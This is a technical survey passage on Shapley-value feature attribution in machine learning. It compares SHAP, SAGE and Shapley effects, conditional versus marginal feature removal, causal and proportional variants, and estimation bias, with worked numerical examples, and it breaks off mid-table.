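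For example, let Y = X1³ + X2, where the features are independent and standard normal. The best linear predictor is f(x) = 3x1 + x2. Its residual, X1³ − 3X1, is uncorrelated with both features, as is true for any best linear predictor. The restricted predictions are 3x1 and x2, so the residual is uncorrelated with them too. The SAGE values and the Shapley effects are therefore the same, 9 for X1 and 1 for X2. However, the model has an expected loss of 6, while x1³ + x2 would predict Y perfectly. The attainable values are 15 for X1 and 1 for X2, so agreement between the two attributions does not show that the model uses all the predictive information in the features.

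The same argument works for correlated features if they are jointly normal, because every restricted prediction of a linear model is then linear in the known features. The argument also explains why the SAGE values in the earlier regression example equalled the Shapley effects on the training data. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, but not in new data.

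Games with different payoffs can produce the same attributions. Let Y = 1.5X1 + 1.5X2 and f(x) = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, again with independent standard normal features. The model gives both features too little weight and includes an interaction that is not in Y. In the variance game, each feature alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 3. In the loss game, each feature alone is worth 2 and both together are worth 3. Each feature is therefore attributed 1.5 in both games, although the second feature added contributes 2 to the variance payoff and only 1 to the loss payoff.

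The totals are equal under a weaker condition: they agree whenever the residual is uncorrelated with the full prediction. This holds for any calibrated model, meaning one whose predictions match the average outcome among cases with the same prediction. The individual shares can still differ. If the weight of X3 in the three-feature example were 0.5 instead of 1, the model would be calibrated and both totals would be 4.5, but the Shapley effects would be 4, 0.25 and 0.25, and the SAGE values would be 4, 0.75 and −0.25.

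For a nearly optimal model, the variance and loss attributions are nearly equal. For each feature, they differ by at most twice the standard deviation of the feature's SHAP values times the root-mean-square distance between the model and the optimal one. This is consistent with the convergence result in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, because the Shapley effects also approach the attainable values.

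Some methods rely on this agreement. *qshap* (2026), a software package for boosted trees, divides R² among the features. It defines a feature's true contribution through the variance of E[Y | X_S], but estimates it from the fall in squared error. The two quantities match because E[Y | X_S] is the best possible prediction from the known features. For a fitted model with systematic errors, they can differ.

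*Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024) explains why this calculation needs its own algorithm. The squared error contains squared predictions, but fast methods such as TreeSHAP divide only the predictions themselves. The covariance formulas would avoid the squares, but they require exact conditional averages, which TreeSHAP's tree-based averages only approximate.

### Two frameworks for comparing the games

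The survey by Covert and colleagues arranges the payoffs by what the analyst measures and whether the measurement covers one case or the whole dataset. Its main entries fit into a small table:

| What the payoff measures | One case | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted prediction | SHAP | – |
| Its loss against the true outcome Y | LossSHAP | SAGE |
| Its loss against the full prediction f(X) | L2X, REAL-X | Shapley effects |

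L2X and REAL-X select a small set of features from which a second model can closely reproduce the full prediction; they do not calculate Shapley values. The survey also lists a payoff between those of LossSHAP and SAGE. This payoff, used by INVASE, averages the loss over the possible outcomes for a given input. With squared error, its Shapley values are the LossSHAP values for the average outcome at that input. For x = (1, 2, −1), the average outcome is 4, so these values are again 12, 6 and −6.

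Moving down the table applies a loss to the restricted prediction, and moving from left to right averages over cases. The upper right cell is empty because, as with signed SHAP values, averaging the restricted prediction would give every coalition the same payoff.

Fumagalli and colleagues separate the choice of game from the removal rule and from how much of each interaction to credit to a feature. A pure effect is what the feature contributes alone, and a full effect is what it contributes when added last. They call the Shapley value a partial effect.

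Their example is F(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, with independent standard normal features. The pure effect of X1 on a single prediction includes only the term x1. The Shapley value adds half of x1·x2 and a third of x1·x2·x3, while the full effect adds all of both interactions. At x = (1, 1, 1), the pure effect is 1, the Shapley value is about 1.83 and the full effect is 3. The values are the same in the variance game, because each term has a variance of 1.

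Several familiar methods fit this scheme. In the variance game with independent features, the first-order Sobol' index is the pure effect, the total index is the full effect and the Shapley effect is the partial effect, up to scaling. In the loss game, SAGE is the partial effect, and the permutation test measures a full effect with marginal removal. The permutation test and Shapley effects therefore differ in both the payoff and the type of effect, so a disagreement between them does not show what difference the payoff makes.

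Fumagalli and colleagues applied their framework to several real datasets. In one example, they trained boosted trees to predict survival on the Titanic and explained the prediction for a 49-year-old man who had boarded at Cherbourg with an expensive upper-class ticket. His sex and age lowered his predicted chance of survival, while his fare, ticket class and port of embarkation raised it. In the variance game for the same model, sex and ticket class mattered most. Fare and port had relatively large full effects, which indicates that they acted partly through interactions. The two results are compatible because the first describes the direction of each feature's influence on one passenger's prediction, while the second describes the spread of predictions across passengers.

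The two games differed more sharply on Californian house prices. In the variance game, latitude and longitude each had a large pure effect and seemed partly redundant. In the loss game, both had negative pure effects but a strong positive interaction, so the model needed both coordinates to locate a house. Fumagalli and colleagues explain the negative effects by marginal removal, which made the predictions worse when only one coordinate was known.

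However, the contrast does not isolate the effect of the payoff, because the variance game used boosted trees and the loss game used a neural network. None of the experiments applies all three games to the same model. They show what each game can reveal in practice, but a controlled comparison has to keep the model and the removal rule fixed, as the three-feature example does.

### Misleading names

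The name of an attribution does not always identify its game. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, develops confidence intervals for a quantity called "conditional SAGE". Its payoff is

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − f_S(X_S))²].

This payoff measures the loss against the model's own output rather than the true outcome. It differs from the variance payoff only by the constant Var(f), which does not affect Shapley values, so the resulting attributions are Shapley effects.

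Gnasso's simulations support this. For a linear model with independent standard normal features and weights of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the true importances are the squared weights, 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. In another simulation, f(x) = 2x1 + x3 and X2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. The true importances of X1 and X2 are 2.72 and 1.28, the same as the Shapley effects calculated above for f(x) = 2x1, because adding the independent X3 does not change them.

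The difference matters when users interpret the results. In the three-feature example, Gnasso's measure would give X3 an importance of 1, and with enough data its confidence interval would exclude zero. A user who mistook this for a SAGE value would conclude that X3 makes the model more accurate, when its SAGE value is −1. Likewise, Gnasso finds that all eight features of a model of concrete strength are statistically significant, with the concrete's age ranked highest. This shows that the features account for variation in the predicted strength, but not that each one reduces the prediction error.

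Gnasso accurately describes the quantity as a feature's contribution to the variance of the model's predictions, so the problem is the name. But the paper also presents its intervals as filling a gap in software such as *xplainfi*, whose version of conditional SAGE divides the model's loss among the features. The intervals are centred on the right value for this loss-based measure only if the residual is uncorrelated with the feature's SHAP values.

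The term "Shapley effects" can also cause confusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* introduces SAGE under the heading "Global Shapley Effects", although its formula includes the true outcome. *SHAFF* (2021), a method based on random forests, estimates the Shapley effects of the noisy outcome Y rather than those of a given model's output. In the three-feature example, these are the attainable values of 4, 1 and 0 divided by the outcome's variance of 6, or about 67%, 17% and 0%. The remaining 17% is noise that no feature explains. The fitted model's Shapley effects, as shares of its own variance, are 76%, 5% and 19%.

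## How the rule for removing features changes each game

The removal rule makes no difference in the three-feature example, because its features are independent. With correlated features, conditional and marginal removal can give different attributions in all three games.

### An unused feature in three games

Suppose X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. The outcome is Y = X1 + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and the model is f(x) = x1. This is the best possible model, and it does not use X2.

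The two rules disagree about only one coalition, the one that contains X2 alone. Conditional removal predicts 0.6x2, the average of X1 among cases with that value of X2. This prediction has a variance of 0.36 and reduces the expected loss by 0.36, from 2 to 1.64. Marginal removal predicts 0, the average of X1 in the whole population, so X2 alone is worth nothing in any of the games. Once X1 is known, adding X2 changes nothing under either rule. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives these attributions:

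| Attribution | X1, conditional | X2, conditional | X1, marginal | X2, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | x1 − 0.3x2 | 0.3x2 | x1 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE value | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |

Both answers for X2 are correct, but they measure different things. Knowing X2 helps predict the model's output when X1 is unknown, so conditional removal gives X2 credit. Marginal removal gives it none because changing X2 alone doesn't change the output.

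The dummy axiom concerns only the payoffs, so crediting X2 does not violate it. But Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that users care whether f itself depends on a feature.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The explanation included body mass index (BMI) as a fifth feature, although the model never received it. Marginal removal gave BMI no credit. Conditional removal gave it some, which left less for the other four, so the explanation depended on which features the analyst chose to list.

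### Negative shares of the variance

Marginal removal gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, but it can give strange results for features the model does use. Let f(x) = x1 − 0.5x2, where the features are again standard normal but now have correlation 0.9. The two terms partly cancel because X1 and X2 tend to be high together, so the output's variance is only 0.35.

| Known features | Marginal prediction | Variance | Conditional prediction | Variance |
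|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | x1 | 1 | 0.55x1 | 0.3025 |
| X2 | −0.5x2 | 0.25 | 0.4x2 | 0.16 |
| X1, X2 | x1 − 0.5x2 | 0.35 | x1 − 0.5x2 | 0.35 |

Under marginal removal, X1 alone has a payoff of 1, almost three times the variance of the full output. Adding X2 then lowers the payoff by 0.65. X2 alone has a payoff of 0.25, so its share of the variance is the average of 0.25 and −0.65, which is −0.20. X1 receives 0.55. Under conditional removal, the shares are about 0.246 for X1 and 0.104 for X2. The guarantee that Shapley effects are never negative therefore depends on the removal rule.

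SHAP values can change sign too. At x = (1, 1), the prediction is 0.5. Marginal removal divides it into 1 for X1 and −0.5 for X2, which are the two terms of the model. Conditional removal gives 0.325 for X1 and 0.175 for X2. X2 has a positive value here because people with a high X2 usually also have a high X1, and their predictions are above average.

In the loss game, suppose that Y = X1 − 0.5X2 + noise, so that the model is optimal. The marginal SAGE values are again 0.55 for X1 and −0.20 for X2, even though deleting the X2 term would raise the expected loss by 0.25. Under conditional removal, a negative value would be a sign of a flaw in the model. Under marginal removal, the negative value comes from the coalition with X2 alone, where the prediction is −0.5x2 although the outcome averages +0.4x2 when X2 = x2.

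Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal partly on these grounds. They prove that, of all predictions that use only the known features, the conditional average is closest to the full model in mean squared error. When only X2 is known, its mean squared distance from f is 0.19. The marginal prediction's distance is 1, which is worse than the 0.35 from always predicting 0. Using such a poor substitute for the model can exaggerate the harm done by removing a feature.

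### Which properties of SAGE survive

Covert and colleagues used marginal removal in their experiments because it is much easier to sample from. In a supplement, they work out how this changes the properties of SAGE:

| Property | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| The values add up to the loss saved by the full model | Yes | Yes, with the same total |
| They are averages of LossSHAP values | Yes | Yes, if LossSHAP uses the same rule |
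| Larger contributions to every coalition never mean a smaller value | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible changes of scale, such as logarithms, do not affect them | Yes | Yes |
| Perfectly correlated features have equal values | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A feature that the model ignores has a value of zero | Not necessarily | Yes |
| For an optimal classifier under cross-entropy, they measure information about the outcome | Yes | No |

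The properties that still hold under marginal removal follow from the Shapley axioms or from the fact that rescaling a feature does not change the predictions. The link to information does not hold because marginally removing features from an optimal model does not generally produce the best prediction from the remaining features.

How a removal rule treats features the model ignores matters when auditors look for discrimination. Covert and colleagues describe a model that uses zip code but not race. Marginal removal can give race a value of zero even if zip code is a close proxy for it. In the correlated pair above, with X1 as the proxy and X2 as the sensitive attribute, the marginal SAGE value of X2 is 0 and the conditional one is 0.18. The zero correctly shows that the model does not use the attribute, but an auditor could mistake it for evidence that the predictions are unrelated to the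 attribute.

The conditional value has the opposite weakness. It shows that the attribute carries information the model uses, but not whether the model uses the attribute itself. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP values to detect hidden dependence on an excluded attribute, though they note that auditors could also check correlations directly for proxies.

### Inputs that never occur

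Marginal removal often makes the model score cases that could not exist. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, imagines a model whose features include age and whether a person has a driver's licence. To explain the prediction for a ten-year-old, marginal removal keeps the age and draws licence status from the whole population, so the model has to score ten-year-olds with licences.

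Less extreme correlations cause the same problem. With a correlation of 0.9, about 95% of people with X1 = 2 have an X2 between 0.93 and 2.67. When marginal removal fills in X2 for such a person, only about 17% of the values it draws fall in that range.

The model had little or no training data for these inputs, so its answers there may be arbitrary. To see how much this can matter, take a pair of features from Janzing and colleagues, where X1 and X2 are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Compare two models:

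f(x) = x1, and g(x) = x1 + 10·x1·(1 − x2).

The models f and g make the same prediction for every real case, because g's extra term is zero whenever x1 = x2. At x = (1, 1), both predict 1, which is 0.5 above average. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.25 for both models. Marginal removal gives x1 0.5 and x2 0 for f, but 3 and −2.5 for g. When only X1 is known, marginal removal fills in X2 = 0 half the time, and g then outputs 11, which it never does for a real case.

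A defender of marginal removal could reply that f and g are different programs and that an explanation should reveal the difference. This is reasonable if the model might receive unusual inputs, for example in an attack or after the population changes. Revealing the difference is less helpful to a person whose prediction would have been the same under either model.

Marginal removal at least preserves the correlations among the missing features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested a cruder rule that draws each missing feature separately, which can produce impossible combinations even among the filled-in features.

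Extrapolation adds no such arbitrary behaviour when the model is linear. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal removal is then equivalent to replacing each missing feature with its mean. Problems can still arise with a linear model, as the negative variance share above shows.

### The dispute over the right rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but approximated it with marginal removal, assuming independent features. Researchers then disagreed about whether to correct the definition or the approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland developed better approximations of the conditional averages. Frye and colleagues also favour conditional removal and object that the marginal rule evaluates models on impossible data.

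Janzing and colleagues argue that such work improves the approximation of the wrong quantity. They separate the true features of a person from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A person's income and rent may influence each other or have a common cause, but inside the computer, each input affects only the output. We can therefore ask what the model would output if we set some inputs to chosen values and left the others as they are. In the notation of causal inference, where do(…) means setting a variable by intervention, the answer is

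E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal rule. The argument requires no knowledge of how the features influence each other in the world, because it concerns only the inputs to the program.

Sundararajan and Najmi showed that several games can have the same prediction as their total but different Shapley values. They also proposed a stronger dummy axiom, under which any feature that never affects f must get zero. Marginal removal satisfies this axiom, but conditional removal does not. However, they criticized both rules using an example that Janzing and colleagues discuss. Let f(x) = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If X1 is 2 in half of all cases and X2 is 2 in 90% of them, the SHAP values at x = (2, 2) are 0.5 and 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry because the model treats the two features identically.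 Janzing and colleagues reply that X1 deserves more credit because its value is further from its average.

Chen and colleagues propose that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. They describe marginal removal as "true to the model" and conditional removal as "true to the data", and support each claim with an experiment.

In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall than the conditional one. However, the test favours the marginal ranking, because the log-odds are linear in the features and a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which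 they fall when that feature alone is set to its average. The experiment also does not show that applicants could change one feature without affecting the others.

For the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to select only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by mean absolute SHAP value recovered more of the 40 with conditional removal, because it also assigned importance to genes the lasso had left out.

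Changing the model had a similar benefit. When Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, marginal removal recovered more of the true genes than it had for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for conditional removal took six hours. Being true to the data also has limits when the model is wrong. In the three-feature example, both rules give the irrelevant X3 a nonzero SHAP value.

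Rozenfeld rejects this compromise and calls conditional removal fundamentally unsound. He shows that with two features, the conditional SHAP values are the average of two causal explanations, one where X1 influences X2 and one where X2 influences X1. For the model f(x) = x1 with a correlation of 0.6, X2 gets 0 in the first explanation and 0.6x2 in the second, so its conditional SHAP value is 0.3x2. He concludes that conditional removal wrongly treats correlation as causation.

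His conclusion assumes that explanations are about causes. We can also read the conditional payoff as a prediction from incomplete information, which makes no causal claim. A doctor who sees an abnormal test result can revise a patient's risk without believing that the test caused the disease. But the doctor would be wrong to tell the patient that changing the test result would change the risk.

### Adding causal knowledge

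The marginal rule ignores how features influence each other in the world, even when researchers know about those influences. If exercise lowers blood pressure, but a model predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone, exercise gets no credit.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) distinguishes intervening on a model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues describe, from intervening on the real features, where setting a feature also changes the features it causes. Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep conditional removal but consider only orders of arrival in which causes come before their effects, and so give up the symmetry axiom.

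For the model f(x) = x1 and a correlation of 0.6, the credit for X2 depends on where the correlation comes from:

| Source of the correlation | Causal SHAP value of X2 | Asymmetric SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 influences X2 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 influences X1 | 0.3x2 | 0.6x2 |
| An unobserved common cause | 0 | 0.3x2 |

If X2 influences X1, setting X2 changes the average of X1 to 0.6x2, so X2 gets credit even though the model does not use it. The asymmetric version gives X2 twice as much credit because it always adds X2 first. If an unobserved variable influences both features, setting X2 has no effect on X1, but the asymmetric version still uses conditional averages, and there is no reason to put either feature first.

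*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the loss game. Its method is SAGE with the missing features drawn from the distribution that would result from intervening on the known ones. In the correlated pair, X2 would have a CAGE value of 0.18 if it influences X1, and 0 otherwise. SAGE's usual marginal approximation assumes independent features but its definition does not, although Breuer and colleagues say that SAGE itself makes this assumption.

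In one simulation with a known causal structure, a linear regression gave its largest weight to a feature that two other features completely determined. SAGE ranked this feature highest, while CAGE ranked it lowest and credited its two causes instead. The pattern was weaker for a neural network.

On data from 1,500 cases in an Alzheimer's study, the two methods gave similar results, although CAGE assigned less importance to some biomarkers that are effects of other features. There was no correct ranking to compare them with, and Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that there may be unobserved common causes. CAGE can work with a partial causal ordering of groups of features, but even that is often unavailable. An error in the ordering would also cause errors in the attributions.

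### Changing the division: proportional marginal effects

In sensitivity analysis, the credit given to unused inputs is called "Shapley's joke". For f(x) = x1 and two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the Shapley effects are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2, so x2 can be credited with almost half the variance even though the model ignores it. This would be unhelpful to an engineer who wants to know which inputs to drop from a simulator.

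In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) keep conditional averages but replace the Shapley value with a different rule for dividing the total variance. They use the dual of the variance game, in which the value of a single input is the variance that remains when all the others are known. With two inputs, each input's share of the total variance is proportional to this value.

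In the correlated pair, a variance of 0.64 remains when only X2 is known, and none remains when only X1 is known. Dividing the total variance of 1 in the ratio 0.64 to 0 gives all of it to X1 and nothing to X2. For f(x) = x1 − 0.5x2 with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 0.19 when only X2 is known and 0.0475 when only X1 is known. This is a ratio of 4 to 1, so X1 gets 0.28 of the total variance of 0.35 and X2 gets 0.07, and neither share is negative.

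With more inputs, the method averages contributions over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, but gives more weight to orders in which the groups that form along the way have small payoffs. An unused input has a payoff of zero in the dual game, so all the weight goes to orders in which it arrives before any input that matters, and it adds nothing in those orders.

Herin and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = x1 + x2, where X3 is correlated with X1 but not used. If the inputs have variance 1 and the correlation is 0.6, the Shapley effects are 0.82, 1 and 0.18, while the proportional marginal effects are 1, 1 and 0. They prove that an input's proportional marginal effect is zero if the model does not use it and positive otherwise, provided that no input is an exact function of the others. They recommend reporting both measures. In this example, the zero shows that the model does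 not use X3, and the Shapley effect of 0.18 shows that X3 carries information about the output through its correlation with X1.

The two measures can also disagree about inputs that the model does use. Let f(x) = 10x1 + x2, where the inputs are almost perfectly correlated, like readings from two thermometers in the same room. The Shapley effects split the total variance of about 121 into about 60.5 each, because either input alone nearly determines the output. The proportional marginal effects are about 119.8 and 1.2. This uneven split is informative if the weights come from a physical law, but in a fitted model, how the weight is divided between two nearly identical inputs may be an accident of the training sample.

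The rule behind proportional marginal effects is not linear, because it divides by the sum of the payoffs. It also requires payoffs that are never negative and never fall when a feature is added. The variance game meets these conditions under conditional removal. The expectation game does not, and neither does the loss game whenever adding a feature makes predictions worse. Proportional marginal effects are therefore not a general replacement for SHAP or SAGE.

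### Changing the payoff: oblique projections

Another solution keeps the Shapley value and changes the payoff. In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) split the output into pieces, one for each set of features, even when the features are correlated. Each piece must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, the piece for the pair X1 and X2 must be uncorrelated with every function of X1 alone and every function of X2 alone. They prove that exactly one such split exists if no group of features determines another and the dependence between them is not too extreme.

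A coalition's payoff is then the sum of the pieces that involve only its members. Geometrically, a conditional average is an orthogonal projection, which finds the closest function of the known features. The new payoff is an oblique projection, which maps onto the same set of functions at a different angle by discarding every piece that involves a missing feature.

For f(x) = x1, the only piece is x1, so X2 gets zero in every game. For f(x) = x1 − 0.5x2, the pieces are x1 and −0.5x2, and the SHAP values at x = (1, 1) are 1 and −0.5. The payoffs for both functions are the same as under marginal removal, so the variance game again gives X2 a share of −0.20 for the second function. The new payoff gives no credit to unused features, but it can still produce negative variance shares.

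Its advantage over marginal removal is that it depends only on the model's output for cases that can occur, so two models that agree on those cases have the same pieces. The theory does not cover the models f and g above, which agreed on real cases but had very different marginal SHAP values, because X1 and X2 were always equal. When two features are exact copies, it is impossible to tell from the data which one the output depends on.

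Interactions complicate the results. *Beyond Shapley Values*, by Il Idrissi and colleagues, considers f(x) = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with correlated standard normal features. Conditional SHAP values for this model contain squares of both features, although its formula has no squared terms. The paper reports that oblique projections give x1 + x1·x2/2 and x2 + x1·x2/2, which match the formula much better.

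But these shares do not follow from the 2023 conditions unless the correlation ρ is zero. The product X1·X2 averages ρx1² among cases with X1 = x1, so it is correlated with a function of X1 alone and cannot be a piece of its own. Part of it has to move into the single-feature pieces. The SHAP value of X1 then becomes

x1 + (x1·x2 − ρ)/2 + ρ(x1² − x2²) / (2(1 + ρ²)).

At x = (2, 1) with ρ = 0.6, this gives about 3.36 for X1 and 1.04 for X2, compared with 3 and 2 in the simpler version. The squares reappear, and the attributions again depend on the correlation as well as the model's formula.

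## Estimating the payoffs and their uncertainty

The payoffs in the examples so far are exact because the distribution of the features is known. For a real model, an analyst has to estimate the payoffs from a finite dataset and a function that returns predictions, which is harder for some games than for others.

### Averages inside a square

To estimate a payoff in the expectation game, the analyst keeps the known features fixed, fills in the missing ones with random draws and averages the predictions. In the three-feature example at x = (1, 2, −1), the payoff when only X1 is known is 2. A single draw gives 2 + 0.5X2 + X3, which is 2 on average and has variance 1.25. Averaging ten draws reduces the variance to 0.125. Because even a one-draw estimate is right on average, the errors tend to cancel when the analyst combines many coalitions into a SHAP value.

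The other two games put this average inside a square. Errors above and below the true average then no longer cancel, because both have positive squares. With m draws per case,

expected estimate of the loss = true loss + E[Var(f(X) | X_S)] / m.

When only X1 is known, the true loss is 2, but ten draws give 2 + 1.25/10 = 2.125 on average. In the variance game, the same ten draws give a payoff of 4.125 instead of 4. Using more cases does not reduce this upward bias, since it is the same in every case.

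This bias carries over into the attributions. The extra term is the variance that the known features leave unexplained, divided by m, so it falls whenever a feature arrives that explains some of the variance. With conditional removal and m draws for every coalition, the average estimate is therefore

SAGE value + Shapley effect / m.

With one draw, the three-feature example gives 8, 1 and 0, the same values you get by averaging losses instead of predictions. With ten draws it gives 4.4, 0.775 and −0.9, so X3 looks slightly less harmful than it is.

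Covert and colleagues' algorithm starts from the average prediction over the whole dataset, so the empty coalition has almost no bias. This makes the total correct, but ten draws would still give 4.225, 0.6 and −1.075. In their experiments, they filled in missing features from a fixed set of 512 cases for three datasets and 128 for MNIST, which makes the bias very small. Because the set is fixed, only a larger set can reduce the remaining error, however long the algorithm runs.

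The analyst can also remove the bias. Gnasso splits the draws in half, averages each half separately to get a and b, and replaces the squared difference with the product (f(X) − a)(f(X) − b). Because the errors in a and b are independent, their product averages zero and the estimate is unbiased. The same method works for the loss game with Y in place of f(X). Alternatively, the analyst can subtract the sample variance of the draws, divided by m, from the squared difference.

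Under squared error and conditional removal, another solution is to use the covariance formulas, which give a feature's SAGE value as the covariance of its SHAP value with 2Y − f(X). This covariance doesn't square any estimated quantity, so a noisy SHAP estimate from one fresh draw per coalition is enough for an unbiased SAGE estimate, although a precise estimate still takes many cases.

None of these corrections is exact for cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier gives the true outcome a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often, depending on the values drawn for the missing features. The average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. Estimating that average from one draw gives a mean loss of 1.20, and estimating it from two gives 0.95. With more draws, the mean loss approaches 0.69 but stays above it.

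### Sampling orders of arrival

Most algorithms work with a random sample of coalitions. The SAGE algorithm gets its sample by drawing orders of arrival:

1. Draw a labelled case and a random order of the features.
2. Calculate the loss of the average prediction for this case.
3. Add the features one at a time. After each, fill in the missing features m times, average the predictions and recalculate the loss. Credit the feature just added with the fall in loss.
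4. Repeat with new cases and orders, and average each feature's credits.

For the case x = (1, 2, −1) with outcome 4, adding the features in the order X2, X3, X1 changes the loss from 16 to 9, back up to 16 and then down to 4. The credits are therefore 7 for X2, −7 for X3 and 12 for X1. They add up to 12, the total reduction in loss for this case, but a single pass gives little information about the SAGE values of 0.75, −1 and 4.

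Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of passes. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. In the three-feature example the gap is 5, so the standard error has to fall below 0.05. X1's credit varies the most from pass to pass, with a variance of 66, so reaching that threshold takes about 26,400 passes, even with exact restricted predictions. Halving the standard error would take four times as many passes.

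An analyst could also calculate LossSHAP values for each case separately and average them. Covert and colleagues found that this took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations. The three-feature example shows why. Differences between cases account for 61 of the total variance of 66, and the order of the features accounts for only 5. Trying 100 orders for each case would reduce the variance per case from 66 to about 61, but would take 100 times as many model evaluations. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that the gap would be smaller if each local explanation stopped earlier, and it disappears with one order per case because the two procedures are then the same.

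For Shapley effects, Song and colleagues proposed two algorithms, which Iooss and Prieur summarise. One goes through every order of the inputs, more than 3.6 million orders for ten inputs. The other samples orders at random. For each coalition in a sampled order, it draws one set of values for the known inputs and three for the missing ones, then calculates the variance of the three outputs.

Three draws are enough because this algorithm uses the dual form of the variance game, whose payoff is the average variance that remains when the other inputs are known. The usual sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of draws, is unbiased even for very small samples. Each estimate is extremely noisy, but the noise averages out over many orders. Unlike the algorithm that covers every order, however, this one doesn't also give accurate Sobol' indices from the same runs.

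With ten inputs, each random order has nine coalitions between the empty and the full one, which requires 27 runs of the simulator. A thousand orders need 27,000 runs, or about three years if each run takes an hour. Iooss and Prieur therefore run the simulator a limited number of times and fit a fast approximation, called a metamodel, to the results. They use kriging, which interpolates between known outputs. They report precise estimates with a reasonable amount of computation, but these are the Shapley effects of the metamodel, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the simulator.

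### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders. It uses the fact that Shapley values are the solution to a regression problem: find one number per feature so that the sum over the features in S is as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅) for all coalitions. The full coalition has to match exactly, and every other non-empty coalition has the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ),

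where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has almost 50,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. But there are so many coalitions of ten that together they still have about a fifth of the combined weight of the single features. KernelSHAP draws a sample of coalitions, estimates their payoffs and solves the regression.

The regression works for any payoff. To estimate LossSHAP values, the analyst replaces the restricted prediction with the reduction in loss on that case. For SAGE, the analyst only needs to estimate the average reduction in loss for each sampled coalition. The only new problem is bias in the estimated payoff, which the regression does not remove.

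TreeSHAP is harder to adapt. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, so by linearity their SHAP values are the sums of the SHAP values for each tree. TreeSHAP can therefore work through one tree at a time, using the tree's structure to account for all coalitions without listing them. The squared error of the whole model does not split up by tree. Gnasso notes that TreeSHAP offers two removal rules, one based on the paths through the trees and one marginal, and that recent versions use the marginal rule by default.

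### Approximating conditional distributions

Marginal removal only needs values from other cases in the dataset, but conditional removal needs values that fit the known features. When there are many features, few real cases will match them, so the analyst has to estimate a conditional distribution for every coalition in the sample.

The simplest method assumes that the features are jointly normal. If X1 and X2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, then X2 given X1 = x1 is normal with mean 0.6x1 and variance 0.64. Similar formulas cover every coalition, so the analyst has to estimate the means, variances and correlations only once. But the method suits only continuous features, and it can produce impossible values such as negative incomes.

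A Gaussian copula relaxes part of this assumption. It converts each feature to a normal scale using its ranks in the data, applies the normal formulas there and converts the results back. A skewed feature such as income keeps its distribution, but the dependence between features is still assumed to be that of a multivariate normal distribution. Vine copulas are more flexible because they build the joint distribution from pairs of features, and each pair can have its own kind of dependence.

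The package *xplainfi* also includes methods that handle a mixture of numbers and categories. Conditional inference trees divide the data into groups with similar known features, so the analyst can draw the missing values from the matching group. Adversarial random forests give a more flexible estimate but take longer to compute.

A surrogate model avoids sampling. The conditional average f_S is the best prediction of f(X) from the known features under squared error, so an analyst can train a second model to predict f(X) with random subsets of the features hidden, and use its predictions to estimate f_S. This replaces the bias from a small number of draws with the surrogate's own error. When the payoff is the loss against f(X), the estimated loss increases by the surrogate's mean squared distance from f_S.

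Gnasso tested what happens when the assumed dependence is wrong. In the simulated data, low values of X1 and X2 occurred together more often than a Gaussian copula allows, but the estimates assumed that copula. On average, the estimated importance of X1 was 0.11 too low and that of X2 was 0.09 too high. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 80% of simulations for X1 and 88% for X2. More data would not fix this kind of error, because a Gaussian copula cannot represent the true dependence.

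### Three sources of error

Even with an unbiased estimate of every payoff, an attribution has up to three other sources of error. The analyst samples only some orders or coalitions, has a finite number of cases, and may have a model that differs from the best possible one. The table gives the size of each error for X3's SAGE value of −1 in the three-feature example. It assumes 500 labelled test cases, one random order for each case and exact restricted predictions.

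| Source of error | Typical size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders | 0.09 | More orders per case |
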